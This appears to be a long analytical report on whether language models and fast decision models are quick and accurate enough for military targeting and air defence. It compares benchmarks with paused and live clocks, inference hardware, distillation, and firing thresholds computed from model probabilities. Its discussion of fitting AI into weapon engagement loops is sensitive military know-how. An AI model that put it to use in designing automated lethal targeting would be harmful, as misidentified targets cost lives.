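A mandatory delay would also make a language model's latency less of a disadvantage. If a narrow system recommends an attack in a tenth of a second and the rule then imposes a five-second wait, a model that gives a short answer in two seconds could use part of the wait to check the recommendation. The check might show that the radio signal used to identify a boat as hostile came from a different vessel. The operator would then have three seconds to read the warning and act on it, about the minimum that the driving studies suggest a person needs.

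## Game tests that keep running while the model thinks

Most tests of language-model agents cannot measure how much a slow answer hurts an agent's performance, because the simulated world stops while the model is working. Ullah and colleagues paused their drone simulation, and the German interceptor simulation probably paused too. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, point out that most work on agents assumes the world changes only when the agent acts. *The World Won't Wait* compares 14 other benchmarks, and in nine of them nothing moves during inference.

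Researchers have good reason to pause a game while the model thinks. *V-MAGE* (2025), a set of visual games, freezes the screen during inference so that a busy server doesn't lower a model's score. In *VideoGameBench* (2025), models took so long to respond that their actions no longer fitted the game, so the designers added a version that waits for each response. Pausing allows a fair comparison of models' judgement, but it would be misleading to treat the score as evidence that a model could control something that doesn't wait.

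*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading it can be to pause the clock while a model thinks. Its agents rescue valuable objects from simulated fires, floods and windstorms. With the clock paused, GPT-5 saved 73% of the value in the fire task, and a simple rule-based program saved 33%. When the fire kept burning during inference, GPT-5 and the program each saved 35%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 71% to 18%. Across the three hazards, GPT-5 took only nine actions per run, compared with the program's 26, and the scene had changed by the time it took each one.

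### Action age

Action age, the gap between observation and action, can be longer than inference latency:

**action age = time when the action takes effect − time of the observation behind it**

Latency usually makes up most of the action age, but an action may also have to wait until the environment can apply it. In a game of Snake in *The World Won't Wait*, the snake moved one square every 667 milliseconds. The model received the board at step 201 and chose to turn left, which was safe at that moment. Its reply took 824 milliseconds, so it missed the next step by 157 milliseconds. The snake moved down another square before the turn took effect at step 203, and turning from there led it into a deadly decoy. If the model received the board exactly at step 201, the action age was 1,333 milliseconds.

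Small differences in latency can therefore have large effects or none. A reply in 660 milliseconds would have taken effect a whole step earlier, when the turn was still safe. The same applies to the loop that assigns interceptors to missiles. If it updates once a second, replies that take 1.1 and 1.9 seconds both take effect after two seconds, while a reply that takes 0.9 seconds takes effect after one.

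### The same games with the clock paused and running

*The World Won't Wait* introduces RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six games. The model receives a text description of the game and a list of legal actions. While the model works on a reply, the game continues with the model's previous action. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a target, such as clearing 260 lines in Tetris. Ten tasks per game are set aside for the final test.

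The main comparison is between GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before it answers, and Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each listed option in one pass without generating text. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per reply on average, and Jev took 0.52 seconds.

| Game | GPT-6.1 Sol, paused | GPT-6.1 Sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario (running and jumping) | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
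| Snake (collecting food) | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris (placing falling pieces) | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple (avoiding obstacles) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird (timing flaps) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

When the games paused while the models thought, GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell by about 97% and Jev's fell by about half. The tasks, instructions and legal actions were the same in both conditions, so this is strong evidence that latency caused the drop in scores.

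GPT-6.1 Sol's live score in Snake works out to one piece of food in ten games. A typical reply took 14 seconds, during which the snake moved 21 squares. Doubling the speed of the games barely changed the model's average because it was already near the minimum, while Jev's average fell to 6.6.

Speed alone did not produce high scores either. The best of the 13 models on the live clock, a decision model called StartLux 27B, averaged 16.62 and took 0.82 seconds per reply. The fastest model replied in a quarter of a second but averaged only 7.42. Advice that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote between games later raised Jev's average to 24.19, which suggests that Jev had lost points to poor decisions as well as delay.

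Average reply times can also hide occasional long delays. Xiaomi promotes its language model MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed for fast inference. The model's median reply time in Mario was 0.88 seconds, but one reply in twenty took 13.6 seconds or more. A defence that must stop every missile would have to plan for those slow replies.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to GPT-6.1 Sol. It ran at medium reasoning effort and might have done better live with less reasoning. Three of the games also adapt programs called jev-snake, jev-tetris and JevBird, so their lists of options may suit a decision model. Neither point explains why GPT-6.1 Sol did so well when the same games paused while it thought.

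### Stronger models and longer deadlines

Newer models face the same problem when they work from screenshots. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small games, including one where the player enters a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games when they ran live and 75% when they paused while it thought. When the games ran 64 times slower, it passed 57%. At that speed, a ten-second reply takes about 0.16 seconds of game time, so the slowed games are a rough guide to what a model 64 times faster could do. The 9% is a poor guide to easier tasks, because the games are deliberately difficult and AI agents checked each one for shortcuts that would let a player avoid acting in real time.

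More reasoning helped little under time pressure. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting lifted its pass rate from 58% to 66% on versions of the games that did not require real-time action, but only from 8% to 9% on the live games. In an earlier test, *ARE* (2025), GPT-5 at high reasoning effort solved 34.4% of time-sensitive tasks when each action took a fixed one second of simulated time, and none when its real thinking time counted.

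Astra did much better when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write code. It wrote a script that located the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, and its live pass rate across all the games rose to 31%. The script was in effect a narrow automated system that acted between the frontier model's replies. A weapon could use a model and a script in the same way, but someone would have to test the script, and there would be no time to test one written during an engagement.

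The fastest model doesn't always perform best. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the similarly named RealtimeBench, tested models on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes. Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 70% with the clock paused to 14% live, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 70% to 24%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest live success rate, about 42%, although it took about four seconds per reply.

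Jev took about half a second. It attempted only the web tasks and appears to have completed about a fifth of them, compared with 52% for Astra. People completed 7%, perhaps because they needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. This is probably because many web tasks leave enough time for several good decisions, while each late decision in a game counts against the player. If so, the web tasks are more like dynamic targeting and the games more like missile defence.

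Tang and colleagues also used an AI judge to classify failures, and it attributed 41% of the failures it could label to poor handling of time. Some of these failures had little to do with latency. In a driving game, for example, Astra saw a gap in the road with clear pavement beside it, chose to wait for a second, and crashed.

### Fitting the model to the time available

A designer who knows the deadline can choose a model to fit it. In 2025, Kang and colleagues tried this with open Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in a trading simulation and the fighting game Street Fighter.

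The researchers varied the size of the model and the precision of its arithmetic. Fast 4-bit arithmetic degrades some layers of a model more than others, so they ran each layer at 16 bits and at 4 bits on the same input and measured how far the outputs differed. They then switched layers to 4 bits, starting with the least affected, and left the rest at 8. The largest model took 801 milliseconds to reply with no layers switched, 713 with 20% switched, and 489 with all of them switched.

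The trading test used second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024. When the gap between buying and selling prices widened, models that answered sooner got better prices. The largest model earned the most, 26.5% in the day, with 20% of its layers at 4 bits. It earned 23.1% with no layers at 4 bits and 12.9% with 40%, and it stopped working at 60%.

The seven-billion-parameter model was faster, but every version of it lost money. Cutting its reply time from 619 to 394 milliseconds increased its loss from 3.3% to 12.9%. A third version replied in 386 milliseconds and lost 7.3%, so faster versions did not always lose more.

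In Street Fighter, the best choice was a smaller model with three billion parameters and 30% of its layers at 4 bits, which replied in about 200 milliseconds. The smallest model replied in 142 milliseconds but did poorly. Its extra speed didn't help because the game accepts only about five actions a second.

The best compromise differed because mistakes do more harm in trading than in a fighting game. A bad trade loses money, so a model that cannot recognise a good opportunity does more harm the more readily it acts. A badly chosen punch does little harm, and the next chance comes a fifth of a second later. The decision to fire on an aircraft that might be friendly is much more like the trade, so a small model could meet the deadline and still be a bad choice.

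In both tests, performance improved as compression made the model faster, then collapsed when further compression made its decisions worse. That pattern is more reliable than exact figures such as the 26.5%, because Kang and colleagues chose the best setting for each model from its results on the same test, and the trading data covers two shares on a single, unusually turbulent day.

### Training a model to stop thinking

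Reasoning models usually learn on problems that stay the same while they think, such as mathematics and coding, so they get little practice at deciding when to stop thinking. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) at the University of Waterloo gave a four-billion-parameter model that practice with the video games Snake and Frogger. They measured time in tokens, and the fastest games advanced after every 50 tokens the model generated, whether or not it had chosen an action.

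The researchers made three changes to the usual training. The practice games kept running while the model reasoned. Each new game state was added to the model's context as soon as it appeared, so the model could revise its decision partway through its reasoning. Finally, the token allowance started at 1,600 per step and fell by about a fifth every 40 rounds of training until it reached 50.

The table gives results for a version of Frogger that the models had not practised, in which the frog must cross the road and come back.

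| How the model was trained | Games won, 400 tokens per step | Games won, 50 tokens per step | Lost by acting too late, 50 tokens | Lost by a wrong move, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a world that waits | 49.2% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| With a fixed cap on reasoning | 97.2% | 24.2% | 0% | 75.8% |
| With all three changes | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

The model trained in a world that waited for it never lost because of a wrong move, but at the fastest setting it always acted too late. The capped model always acted in time, but often before it had finished reasoning. The model trained with all three changes made some wrong moves and some late ones, but won far more often than either. Averaged across speeds, it beat the best method not trained under time pressure by 33% on familiar tasks and 55% on new ones.

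This weakens the argument that a reasoning model must be too slow, because part of the delay comes from behaviour that training can change. At 60 tokens per second, 50 tokens take about 0.8 seconds, short enough for some missile defence decisions. But the experiment used a small model and simple two-dimensional games, and nobody knows whether a frontier model would keep its advantages after similar training. The method also needs an environment whose clock trainers can control. Armed forces could use simulators if the simulated attacks resembled real ones.

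Alternatively, two models can share the work. Wen and colleagues ran a slow planner alongside a fast model that could read the planner's unfinished reasoning. As time pressure rose, the score of a planner working alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while the pair's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. In the Waterloo tests, however, the same arrangement did much worse than the model trained with all three changes. The approach has also worked in the war game StarCraft II. In *JEV-Star* (2026), Jev chose the moves while GPT-6 revised the plan about once a minute. Together they won at difficulty levels up to 7 but lost at level 8, in a test of only five games.

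### How far the results apply to weapons

The scores do not transfer to military systems, because the designers chose how fast each game runs. If the snake moved once a minute, GPT-6.1 Sol would probably score close to its paused result. But in an air defence system, as in the games, a late order is based on outdated information.

RealtimeBench is easier than a real engagement partly because it gives the model an accurate description of the game and a list of legal moves, so the model never has to work out what it is looking at. This matters less for a gun like Phalanx, whose radar already supplies range, speed and heading, but it is a serious gap for a case like the Patriot in 2003, when the system labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile. Reply times in these games don't measure how well a model would question such a label.

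The games also lack an enemy who tries to exploit the delay. Snake contains deadly decoys, but nobody places them in response to what the model does. A missile can swerve after the defender has observed it, and the error in its predicted position grows with the square of the delay. At a sideways acceleration of 50 metres per second squared, about five times that of gravity, the missile is about 6 metres off its predicted path after half a second and 100 metres off after two seconds. Latency could therefore harm performance more against such a missile than it does in the games.

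It could hurt performance less against targets that fly straight, like those in the German simulation, because their positions are predictable. Bird is somewhat similar because the model picks a whole schedule of flaps in advance. Jev scored about the same in Bird live as when the game paused.

Delay also matters less when the opponent is slow too. In the head-to-head matches of *OmniGameArena* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest average win rate although it took about 16 seconds per decision, while its rivals took 4 to 7. All the players were language models and had to act on old information. Two headquarters that both used such models to plan strikes would be in a similar position, but a ship under missile attack would not, because the missile keeps flying while the defender's model generates a response.

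## OpenAI's Ultrafast service: a frontier model at 750 tokens per second

A model can respond sooner if it is trained to reason in fewer tokens or runs on hardware that generates each token faster. On 13 August 2026 OpenAI announced Ultrafast, a service that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, for a small group of business customers. The service generated up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026).

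The two figures imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Generating 1,000 tokens takes about 19 seconds at that speed, compared with 1.3 seconds at 750 tokens per second. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 5.6 kilometres in the longer time and 400 metres in the shorter.

The chips come from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a dinner plate. OpenAI had used them in February for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes it as a smaller model for programming. With Ultrafast, customers could have both the speed and the stronger model, while the latency argument is based on the assumption that armed forces can't have both.

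### Why a model normally writes slowly

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often hundreds of billions of them. On a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for language models, most of the weights are stored in memory outside the processor, which has to fetch them again for each token. In Cerebras's account of the service, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, Er (2026) identifies this data movement as the bottleneck.

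Suppose a model has to read 100 gigabytes of weights from memory for each token, and the memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes per second. Each read takes 20 milliseconds, so the model can't generate more than 50 tokens per second, however fast the processor does the arithmetic. Reaching 750 tokens per second would require memory 15 times as fast. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI keeps the size of its models secret.

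Providers can split a model across several GPUs that fetch in parallel, but the GPUs then have to exchange results for every token. Providers also answer many users at once, so one fetch serves all of them. This makes each answer cheaper but not faster, and is one reason fast services cost more.

Cerebras builds 44 gigabytes of memory into each processor and stores the model's weights there. Each processor holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, would need about 23 of these processors for the weights alone.

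Speculative decoding is a software method that works on either kind of hardware. It takes advantage of the fact that a language model reads faster than it writes. A small model drafts, say, four tokens, and the large model checks all four in one pass, fetching its weights only once. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token with its own, and the small model starts drafting again from there. If the large model accepts all four, it adds a fifth from the same pass. When each drafted token has an 80% chance of acceptance, the average pass yields

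**1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens**

If drafting makes each pass a fifth longer, the model writes about 2.8 times as fast. With a 50% chance of acceptance, it writes only 1.6 times as fast. The method therefore helps least with text that the small model predicts poorly, which might include a description of an unfamiliar attack. It need not reduce quality, because a suitable rule for accepting tokens preserves the distribution of answers that the large model would produce alone. OpenAI and Cerebras did not say in their announcements whether Ultrafast uses this method.

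### What faster writing leaves unchanged

An agent's whole task speeds up by less than its writing does. On GDP-Val, a test of professional work, Er reports that Ultrafast finished 5.6 times sooner than the standard service. If *f* is the share of the original time that the model spent writing, and the writing became 14 times faster, then

**(1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ 14 = 1 ÷ 5.6**

This gives an *f* of about 0.88. Everything other than writing took the remaining 12% of the original time, and nearly two thirds of the time left after the speed-up. Even if the model had written instantly, the tasks would have run less than nine times faster. The true non-writing share is probably somewhat smaller than 12%, since 14 times is the maximum speed-up and the model may not have reached it throughout.

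Some of that other time is spent reading the input, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol hasta 14 veces*. GPT-5.6 models accept prompts of up to 1.05 million tokens, according to the research group Epoch AI. If a server reads 20,000 tokens per second, it takes five seconds to read a 100,000-token file of intelligence reports before the model writes anything.

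Generating tokens faster shortens the time between tool calls but not the calls themselves. An agent that runs ten radar calculations of half a second each still spends five seconds on them.

People may also use the extra speed for something other than getting an answer sooner. Hamidou Dia, a vice president at Google Cloud, told Journal du Net in *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* that some Google teams work to a "latency budget". A team that cuts a ten-second process to five seconds can use the other five elsewhere. A military team with a ten-second limit would be tempted to do the same. In ten seconds, a model can generate about 540 tokens at the standard speed and 7,500 at Ultrafast's maximum. Using the full ten seconds for a longer answer might well improve it, but the answer would arrive no sooner.

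Er reports, for example, that Cerebras's own test of Ultrafast on the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with reasoning effort set very high, took 11 hours and 11 minutes. That is an average of 16 seconds per question if the model answered them one at a time, and more if it worked on several at once. The slow reasoning step in the earlier worked example also took 16 seconds, but it produced 900 tokens, while a model running at 750 tokens per second could write 12,000 in that time.

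### Newer models and their response times

Ultrafast has since reached newer models. In September OpenAI opened it to API users and to subscribers on a new $500-a-month plan, with up to 300 tokens per second in its coding and office apps, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier*. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as available on Ultrafast. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes a November post in which Sam Altman recommended Ultrafast on GPT-6.2 Sol but did not mention an Ultrafast version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger model.

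The Astra version runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and generates text up to eight times faster than the standard version, according to Nvidia's Harris (2026) in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*. OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs on those GPUs. Much of the speed gain is therefore possible on widely used hardware, so fast frontier models are less likely to stay rare.

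The independent tester Artificial Analysis has timed GPT-6 Astra at each of its five levels of reasoning effort. The third column below, from its *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the wait until the answer begins, including reasoning time. The last column is an estimate that assumes one second of the wait is fixed and the rest shrinks eightfold.

| Reasoning effort | Score on the tester's index | Wait for the answer to begin | Estimated wait with Ultrafast |
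|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Medium | 52 | 5.9 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| High | 55 | 36.7 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Extra high | 55 | 96.5 seconds | 12.9 seconds |
| Maximum | 57 | 200.4 seconds | 25.9 seconds |

Raising the effort setting from low to medium adds nine points and less than three seconds, while raising it from medium to maximum adds five points and more than three minutes. A designer with a tight deadline would probably choose medium effort and lose little, at least on the office, coding and science tasks that the index covers. Long reasoning might help more or less in air defence than it does on those tasks.

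Whole tasks on the index take much longer than a single reply. GPT-6 Astra spends 3.1 minutes writing per task at low effort and 19.2 minutes at maximum effort. At eight times the speed, these times would fall to 23 seconds and 2.4 minutes.

GPT-6.2 Astra probably answers sooner than GPT-6 Astra because it generates fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model used 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on a newer version of GDP-Val and scored 6.2 points higher. If the same reduction applied at high effort and the generation speed stayed the same, the 36.7-second wait would fall to about 29 seconds.

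Generating fewer tokens can also reduce accuracy. GitLab, which hosts software projects, found that GPT-6 Astra used 42.7% fewer tokens per run than GPT-5.6 Sol and typically finished 43.4% sooner. But it solved 63.3% of the tasks, compared with 76.7% for the older model.

The best guide to the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the previous version, Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis measured at 69 tokens per second at maximum effort. At low effort, its answers began after 2.27 seconds. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that the new version is up to 30% faster, which would bring it to about 90 tokens per second. An optional fast mode multiplies the speed by up to 2.5 for twice the price, so it might reach about 220. But Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, according to TecAdmin's *November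 2026 AI Models* (2026), so a designer can't turn reasoning off to get a quicker answer.

Google competes on speed too. In May it advertised Gemini 3.5 Flash as four times faster than other frontier models in its class, according to Journal du Net. The Gemini 4 models, released in October and November, may have quite different response times.

### Which decisions a frontier model now has time for

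At 750 tokens per second, with the same one-second wait, the earlier 900-token reasoning step takes 2.2 seconds instead of 16, and ten steps take 22 seconds instead of 160. The table leaves out tool calls and link delay, as before.

| Decision | Time available | One step (2.2 seconds) | Ten steps (22 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a radar from pulse to pulse | About 0.0005 seconds | About 4,000 times too slow | Far too slow |
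| Intercepting a missile or shell | Milliseconds to about ten seconds | Fits only the longer cases | Too slow |
| Stopping ten drones one at a time | About 3 seconds each | Just fits | Too slow |
| Stopping one small drone | About 33 seconds | Fits | Fits, with 11 seconds left |
| Choosing an interceptor in the 90-second missile scenario | About 40 seconds | Fits | Fits |
| Answering an unfamiliar radar | Seconds to minutes | Usually fits | Often fits |
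| Dynamic targeting | Minutes to hours | Fits | Fits |

The biggest change is in the middle of the table. A ten-step agent used to be far too slow for a single drone or the 90-second scenario, and now it has time for both. Answering an unfamiliar radar also looks more practical. When a computer system fails, OpenAI's engineers face a similar problem, and they use Ultrafast to read logs and test explanations while the evidence is still changing. The engineers remain responsible for the decisions.

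At 750 tokens per second, the model is still too slow for the fastest loops. When Phalanx opens fire, a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second is about 2 seconds away, which is slightly less time than the agent needs for one step. Even a single token takes 1.3 milliseconds, longer than the gap between radar pulses.

Some of the new results would not hold at 300 tokens per second, where one step takes 4 seconds and ten take 40. That would be too slow for one step on each of the ten drones or ten steps on a single drone, and the 90-second scenario would have no time to spare. An eightfold or fourteenfold speedup is also well short of the 64-fold slowdown at which GPT-6 Astra passed 57% of Aggarwal and Welleck's live games.

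A weapon designer would also need to know how slow the slowest replies could be. According to Diario TI, OpenAI made no service-level commitments at the preview and did not say what share of requests would reach the maximum speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises more consistent speed than the standard service, even at peak demand, but Fast mode is at most 2.5 times faster than standard. The armed forces could avoid queues by reserving hardware for themselves, but they would pay for it even when it stood idle.

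### Getting the answer to the weapon

This hardware sits in data centres. OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras covers 750 megawatts of computing capacity by 2028, about the output of a large power station. A single copy of a model needs only a tiny part of that, but 23 plate-sized processors with their power supplies and cooling would not fit in a missile or a small drone. A warship or a large base might have room. But OpenAI sells Ultrafast only as a cloud service, and its Pentagon contract also limits its models to the cloud. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether Ultrafast is available on the Pentagon's classified networks.

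A weapon can therefore use Ultrafast only over a communications link, and the link's delay takes up a larger share of each step when the model is faster. At launch, customers in the United Arab Emirates had to reach Ultrafast through OpenAI's global service rather than local data centres, according to tbreak. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip to a server 10,000 kilometres away takes at least 0.1 seconds. A geostationary relay adds half a second, which is 3% of a 16-second step but 23% of a 2.2-second one.

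The delay also depends on where the agent's tools are. If the databases and calculations are in the same data centre as the model, a ten-step agent crosses the satellite link once in each direction, adding half a second. If each step needs a fresh reading from the ship's radar, the agent makes ten round trips, adding five seconds.

Losing a network connection matters much more than having a slow one. Even if the crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds, Ultrafast could have completed a reasoning step in time. But the battery was cut off from the wider network, so the crew probably couldn't have reached the service.

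## Decision models and distillation: moving a large model's judgement into a fast one

A large model can do its reasoning before an engagement, and a faster system can apply the results during it, even if the battery has lost its link. Engineers can train a smaller model on the large model's answers, have the large model write instructions for a fast model, or have it write the control code.

### Reasoning before the engagement

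In distillation, engineers call the large model the teacher and the fast one the student. The teacher's latency hardly matters while it produces the answers used to train the student. At 16 seconds per track, one copy of the teacher would get through 100,000 simulated aircraft and missile tracks in 18 and a half days, and a hundred copies would take under five hours.

A student model can learn to skip the reasoning on some tasks but not on others. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model to give immediately the answers it had previously reached step by step. Its accuracy at joining the last letters of several words rose from 30% to 98%, but the method did not help with school mathematics. The student was as large as the teacher, so a smaller one might do worse. A judgement that depends on several linked inferences,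 like the one that might have saved the Tornado in 2003, is probably more like the mathematics.

Written instructions leave the fast model's weights unchanged. The large model analyses the task and writes rules in plain language, which the fast model receives with every request.

Control code removes the need for a language model in the loop. In Aggarwal and Welleck's games, letting GPT-6 Astra write code more than tripled its live pass rate. Engineers can read a program line by line before anyone relies on it. They can also read instructions, but the fast model may not follow them. They can do little to check a distilled model except try many inputs and look at the answers.

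### How a decision model answers

Decision models are a recent kind of fast model that could serve as the student. TypeSafe AI, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida, launched Jev in September 2026. OpenAI opened its Decisions API, built on the small model GPT-6 Luna, to all customers in October.

According to *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), a decision model reads a state *s*, a question *q* and a set of options *O*, and returns

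***p*(option | *s*, *q*, *O*)**

for every option, from a single pass through the network. In air defence, the state might be a radar track and the day's flight plan, and the question might be what the object is. The model could answer 0.85 for a missile, 0.12 for a friendly aircraft and 0.03 for something else.

Developers build most open decision models by training ordinary Qwen language models on examples of decisions. Others are unmodified language models with software that reads the probabilities they assign to the answer letters (A, B, C and so on). OpenAI's head of API, Nikunj Handa, said his team had retuned Luna and cut some response times from 1–3 seconds to 100–180 milliseconds, according to UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*.

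The model supplies only probabilities, and the developer decides what the software does with them, as Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* explains. Suppose *p* is the probability that an object is a missile, *F* is the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft, and *M* is the harm of letting a missile through. Firing then does less expected harm than waiting when

***p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)**

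If shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad as letting a missile through, the system should fire only when the model gives at least a 0.9 probability that the object is a missile. At 0.85, it should hold fire. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the objects it scores at 0.9 are missiles.

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), Almeida writes that Jev cannot hallucinate. It can't invent an option that isn't on its list, but it can still choose the wrong one. If the right answer is missing, Jev has to divide its probability among wrong answers unless the list includes "none of these".

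The list also limits which problems the model can handle. For example, there are 3.6 million ways to pair ten interceptors with ten missiles, far too many to list. Engineers could ask a separate question for each interceptor, but two answers might name the same missile, so conventional software would still have to settle the conflicts. Each question would also have ten options, the most that one of the models in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) can handle.

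For mobile phone networks, *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) describes these models as plausible in control loops that allow milliseconds to seconds, and leaves loops faster than 10 milliseconds to embedded hardware. These times include the whole delay from collecting the data to carrying out the action. The paper also recommends checking every chosen action and having a fallback for unfamiliar or risky situations. By these time limits, a decision model might help choose when to fire a gun like Phalanx but should not correct its aim.

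### Accuracy on single decisions

Chen and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, built System1-Arena, a benchmark with 92,125 questions and 138 interactive environments, to find out which decisions a fast model can handle. They tested 30 models, ten of them decision models. The questions cover subjects such as phishing emails, software faults and medical triage. None of the tasks involves weapons. The accuracy figures below exclude questions about an agent's actions.

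| Model | How it answers | Accuracy on single decisions | Median response time | Success in interactive environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Decisions API | Decision model | 68.6% | 0.14 seconds | 16.9% |
| Jev | Decision model | 72.6% | 0.32 seconds | 17.4% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | Decision model | 73.0% | 0.23 seconds | 26.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Language model, answer letter only | 73.9% | 0.06 seconds | 32.9% |
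| GPT-6 Luna | Generates text | 71.2% | 1.3 seconds | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reasons, then generates text | 81.1% | 2.3 seconds | Not tested |

A missile flying at 1,000 metres per second covers 140 metres in the time the Decisions API takes to respond, and 2.3 kilometres in the time Claude Opus 5.5 takes. But the Decisions API gives about two thirds more wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5. The Decisions API's response time includes the delay from an ordinary network connection. A geostationary relay would add about half a second, making the exchange more than four times as long.

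The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. On safety and moderation questions, such as whether a message is harmful, Jev scored 86.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86.2%. On tables and logs, Jev scored 78.7% and Claude scored 95.2%. On forecasting, the best decision model scored 48.3% and Claude scored 61.6%. A decision model may therefore be reasonable for sorting objects into familiar types but poor at predicting what an enemy will do next.

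Gemma's result suggests that most of the speed comes from leaving out reasoning and text. Although Gemma is an ordinary open language model, it was faster than the decision models and slightly more accurate. However, it ran on a local server, so it avoided the network delay of the hosted services.

Gemma was poorly calibrated. It gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, although only about 74% of its answers were correct. A firing threshold of 0.9 would be nearly useless with Gemma because it would let most of the mistakes through. Chen and colleagues measured calibration partly with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a question with two options, a correct answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.02 and a wrong one scores 1.62. Jev averaged 0.349 and Gemma 0.474.

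Adding some reasoning improved accuracy but could make calibration worse. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen3.8-27B write up to 2,048 reasoning tokens, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its average confidence rose much more, from 81.4% to 97.4%. Cutting the reasoning short was sometimes worse than having none. DiffusionGemma's accuracy fell from 69.7% without reasoning to 56.3% with a limit of 128 tokens. A weapon that interrupts a model's reasoning at a deadline and uses its best guess so far could therefore do worse than one whose model answers without reasoning.

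The comparison closest to distillation is between five decision models and the language models they come from. It is only indirect evidence about distillation, because specialised training can produce a decision model without a teacher. On the single decisions in the table, Microsoft-Decision-1 was 5.6 percentage points more accurate than the model it was trained from, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B. On individual steps of an agent's work, however, all five were less accurate than the models they came from, by 1.2 to 19.3 percentage points.

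### Long tasks and a running clock

In the interactive environments, each choice changes the situation the model faces next. GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 22.9% of episodes when it generated text and in 16.9% through the Decisions API. Since the underlying model is the same, this is good evidence that the faster interface lowers success on long tasks. The four smallest decision models, each with eight billion parameters or fewer, succeeded in at most 3.1% of episodes.

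Accuracy on single steps was a poor guide to success on whole tasks. Jev, Vega-27B and Qwen3.5-9B each got 67.8% of individual steps right, but their success rates on whole tasks were 17.4%, 26.5% and 5.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right and a single mistake fails the task, it completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. Shooting at a single missile may take only one or two decisions, while defending a base against a long drone attack takes many.

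In 14 of the environments, the clock keeps running while a model decides, and the previous action continues for the model's median delay. Using the median makes the tests repeatable but leaves out occasional slow replies.

Jev did poorly in most of these environments. It got a simulated car through a roundabout in seven of ten runs and across an intersection in three, but it never succeeded at driving on a highway or merging into traffic. In the shooting game Doom, it completed the basic scenario in three of ten runs and failed every run of the other two scenarios that have a success criterion. It also failed all ten attempts to guide a quadrotor through a series of waypoints, although it only had to choose positions and a conventional controller did the flying.

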